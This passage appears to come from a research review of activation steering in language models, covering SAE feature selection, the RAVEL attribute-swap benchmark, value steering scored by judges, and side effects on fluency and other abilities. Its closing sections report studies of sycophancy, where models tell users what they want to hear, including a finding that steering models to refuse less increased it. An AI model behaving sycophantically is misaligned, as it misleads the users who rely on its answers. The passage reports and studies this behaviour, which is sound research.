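Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores from a steering test on Gemma-2-9B and reported a two- to threefold improvement over scores that other researchers had published for the same features. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2 times as high). The filter removes features without finding better ones for the same concepts, so the filtered average seems to cover only the concepts that are easier to steer. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

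Other work supports the general distinction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering a concept had no effect when the concept was present in a model's representations but not aligned with its outputs. Across five models, a measure of this alignment correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding related features that a concept has split into. That fits the low completeness in the four-concept experiment.

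Mueller and colleagues suggest that the distinction may explain their results, since they chose features by how well they detect a concept. But they also repeated the steering test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the last-layer classifier. These features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. The output score doesn't measure effects on other concepts either, only whether the intended tokens become more likely.

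Some of the off-target effects may come from the classifiers. They were accurate on ordinary sentences, and each was near chance at predicting other concepts, but setting a feature to five times its maximum can produce representations unlike any in the training data. A classifier's output on those representations may no longer correspond to what the model would write. The paper's sample texts show that steering does affect the writing. For example, steering Gemma towards science turned a story opening into one about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. But there are too few examples to measure side effects.

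The study also covers only two small models, four categorical concepts and sentences from a narrow grammar. These restrictions made it possible to label every sentence correctly. Real text contains far more concepts, including continuous ones, so we can't infer from these ratios how often steering fails in practice.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

An earlier test kept edits closer to the model's normal range by copying values from real inputs. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B about attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. To test a feature for "continent", they replaced its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

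The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute to the new value, and the isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average. The table gives results on entities and on prompts that the researchers had not used for fitting.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
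| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On this test, which focused on facts the model already knew, an edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the target but would always preserve everything else. The sparse autoencoder therefore did no better than leaving the model alone, although researchers have since developed better autoencoders. Training directly on the result of the edits worked best, and including the other attributes improved the results further.

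Even the best method could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these same pairs, which suggests that the overlap comes from the model and not from the fitting. Complete separation of country and language may not be desirable, because if Paris were in Japan, one would expect more people there to speak Japanese. Language and continent could be separated.

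The isolation score for the "country" feature also depended on the layer, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A test at a single layer could therefore make two attributes look more entangled than they are elsewhere in the network.

### Side effects in generated text

Pan and colleagues measured spillover in complete answers. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards each of their four values on 200 climate questions. Language-model judges then decided whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized each value more. If steering has no effect on a value, the judges should choose the steered answer 50 percent of the time.

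| Directions | Correction with G⁻¹ | Steered answer chosen, target value | Steered answer chosen, other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | No | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Difference of means | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| First principal component | No | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| First principal component | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| Classifier weights | No | 55.5% | 49.7% |

The paper's main measure subtracts the last column from the one before it. For the difference of means, the correction raises this measure from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points, mostly because the last column falls below 50 percent. The corrected answers placed less emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did, whereas without the correction that emphasis hardly changed on average. For the principal components, however, the correction strengthened the target effect and left the other values near 50 percent.

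The uncorrected result is surprising because the difference-of-means directions overlap enough that the other values should have reached about 53 to 55 percent if judgements shifted in proportion to scores. Perhaps an answer that covers one value in more detail has less room for the others, which would offset the spillover. Increases for some values and decreases for others may also cancel out in the average.

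Pan and colleagues also report that the directions that detect a value are nearly orthogonal to those that steer it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller model, steering with classifier weights changed the target value about as much as steering with the uncorrected difference of means, although they call the classifier directions "causally inert". The classifiers detect whether a question involves a value, while the steering directions come from prompts to speak for that value, so the two kinds of direction also represent different things, much like the input and output features of Arad and colleagues.

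Broader tests measure side effects on general abilities instead of on individual concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, using up to 500 target concepts. It combined eleven measures of side effects, covering fluency, knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety. If a method that edits representations made the model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did, it also caused larger side effects.

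Simple directions had some of the worst trade-offs. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering with the difference of means raised the concept rating by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26. A prompt raised the rating by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated ability, and steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of entangled concepts, because general damage from the edit would not depend on the direction of steering.

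The side effects of steering depend on the behaviour being steered. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), effects on reasoning stayed below 2 percent. Steering models to refuse less often consistently worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Effects on bias and moral judgement varied between models.

Steering tests on sycophancy have had mixed results. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) steered Qwen3-30B, the largest model in these tests, towards or away from sycophantic agreement, and genuine agreement with correct statements hardly changed. Selectivity was 4.5 when steering sycophantic agreement and 2.9 when steering genuine agreement. These scores are much higher than those for the autoencoder features, partly because the autoencoder scores compare the target effect with the sum of seven to nine off-target effects. Using the average off-target effect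 instead would raise the autoencoder scores from 0.29 to about 2.3 and from 0.84 to about 6.7.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) looked at a different neighbouring behaviour, rational updating, which means changing one's answer for a good reason. The direction for yielding to pressure overlapped with the direction for rational updating, and suppressing one often suppressed the other. The overlap varied between models and datasets, and selective steering was easier where the overlap was weaker. Making the two directions orthogonal did not reliably make steering selective. In Llama 3.1, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, two steering settings were selective before the change and only one afterwards.
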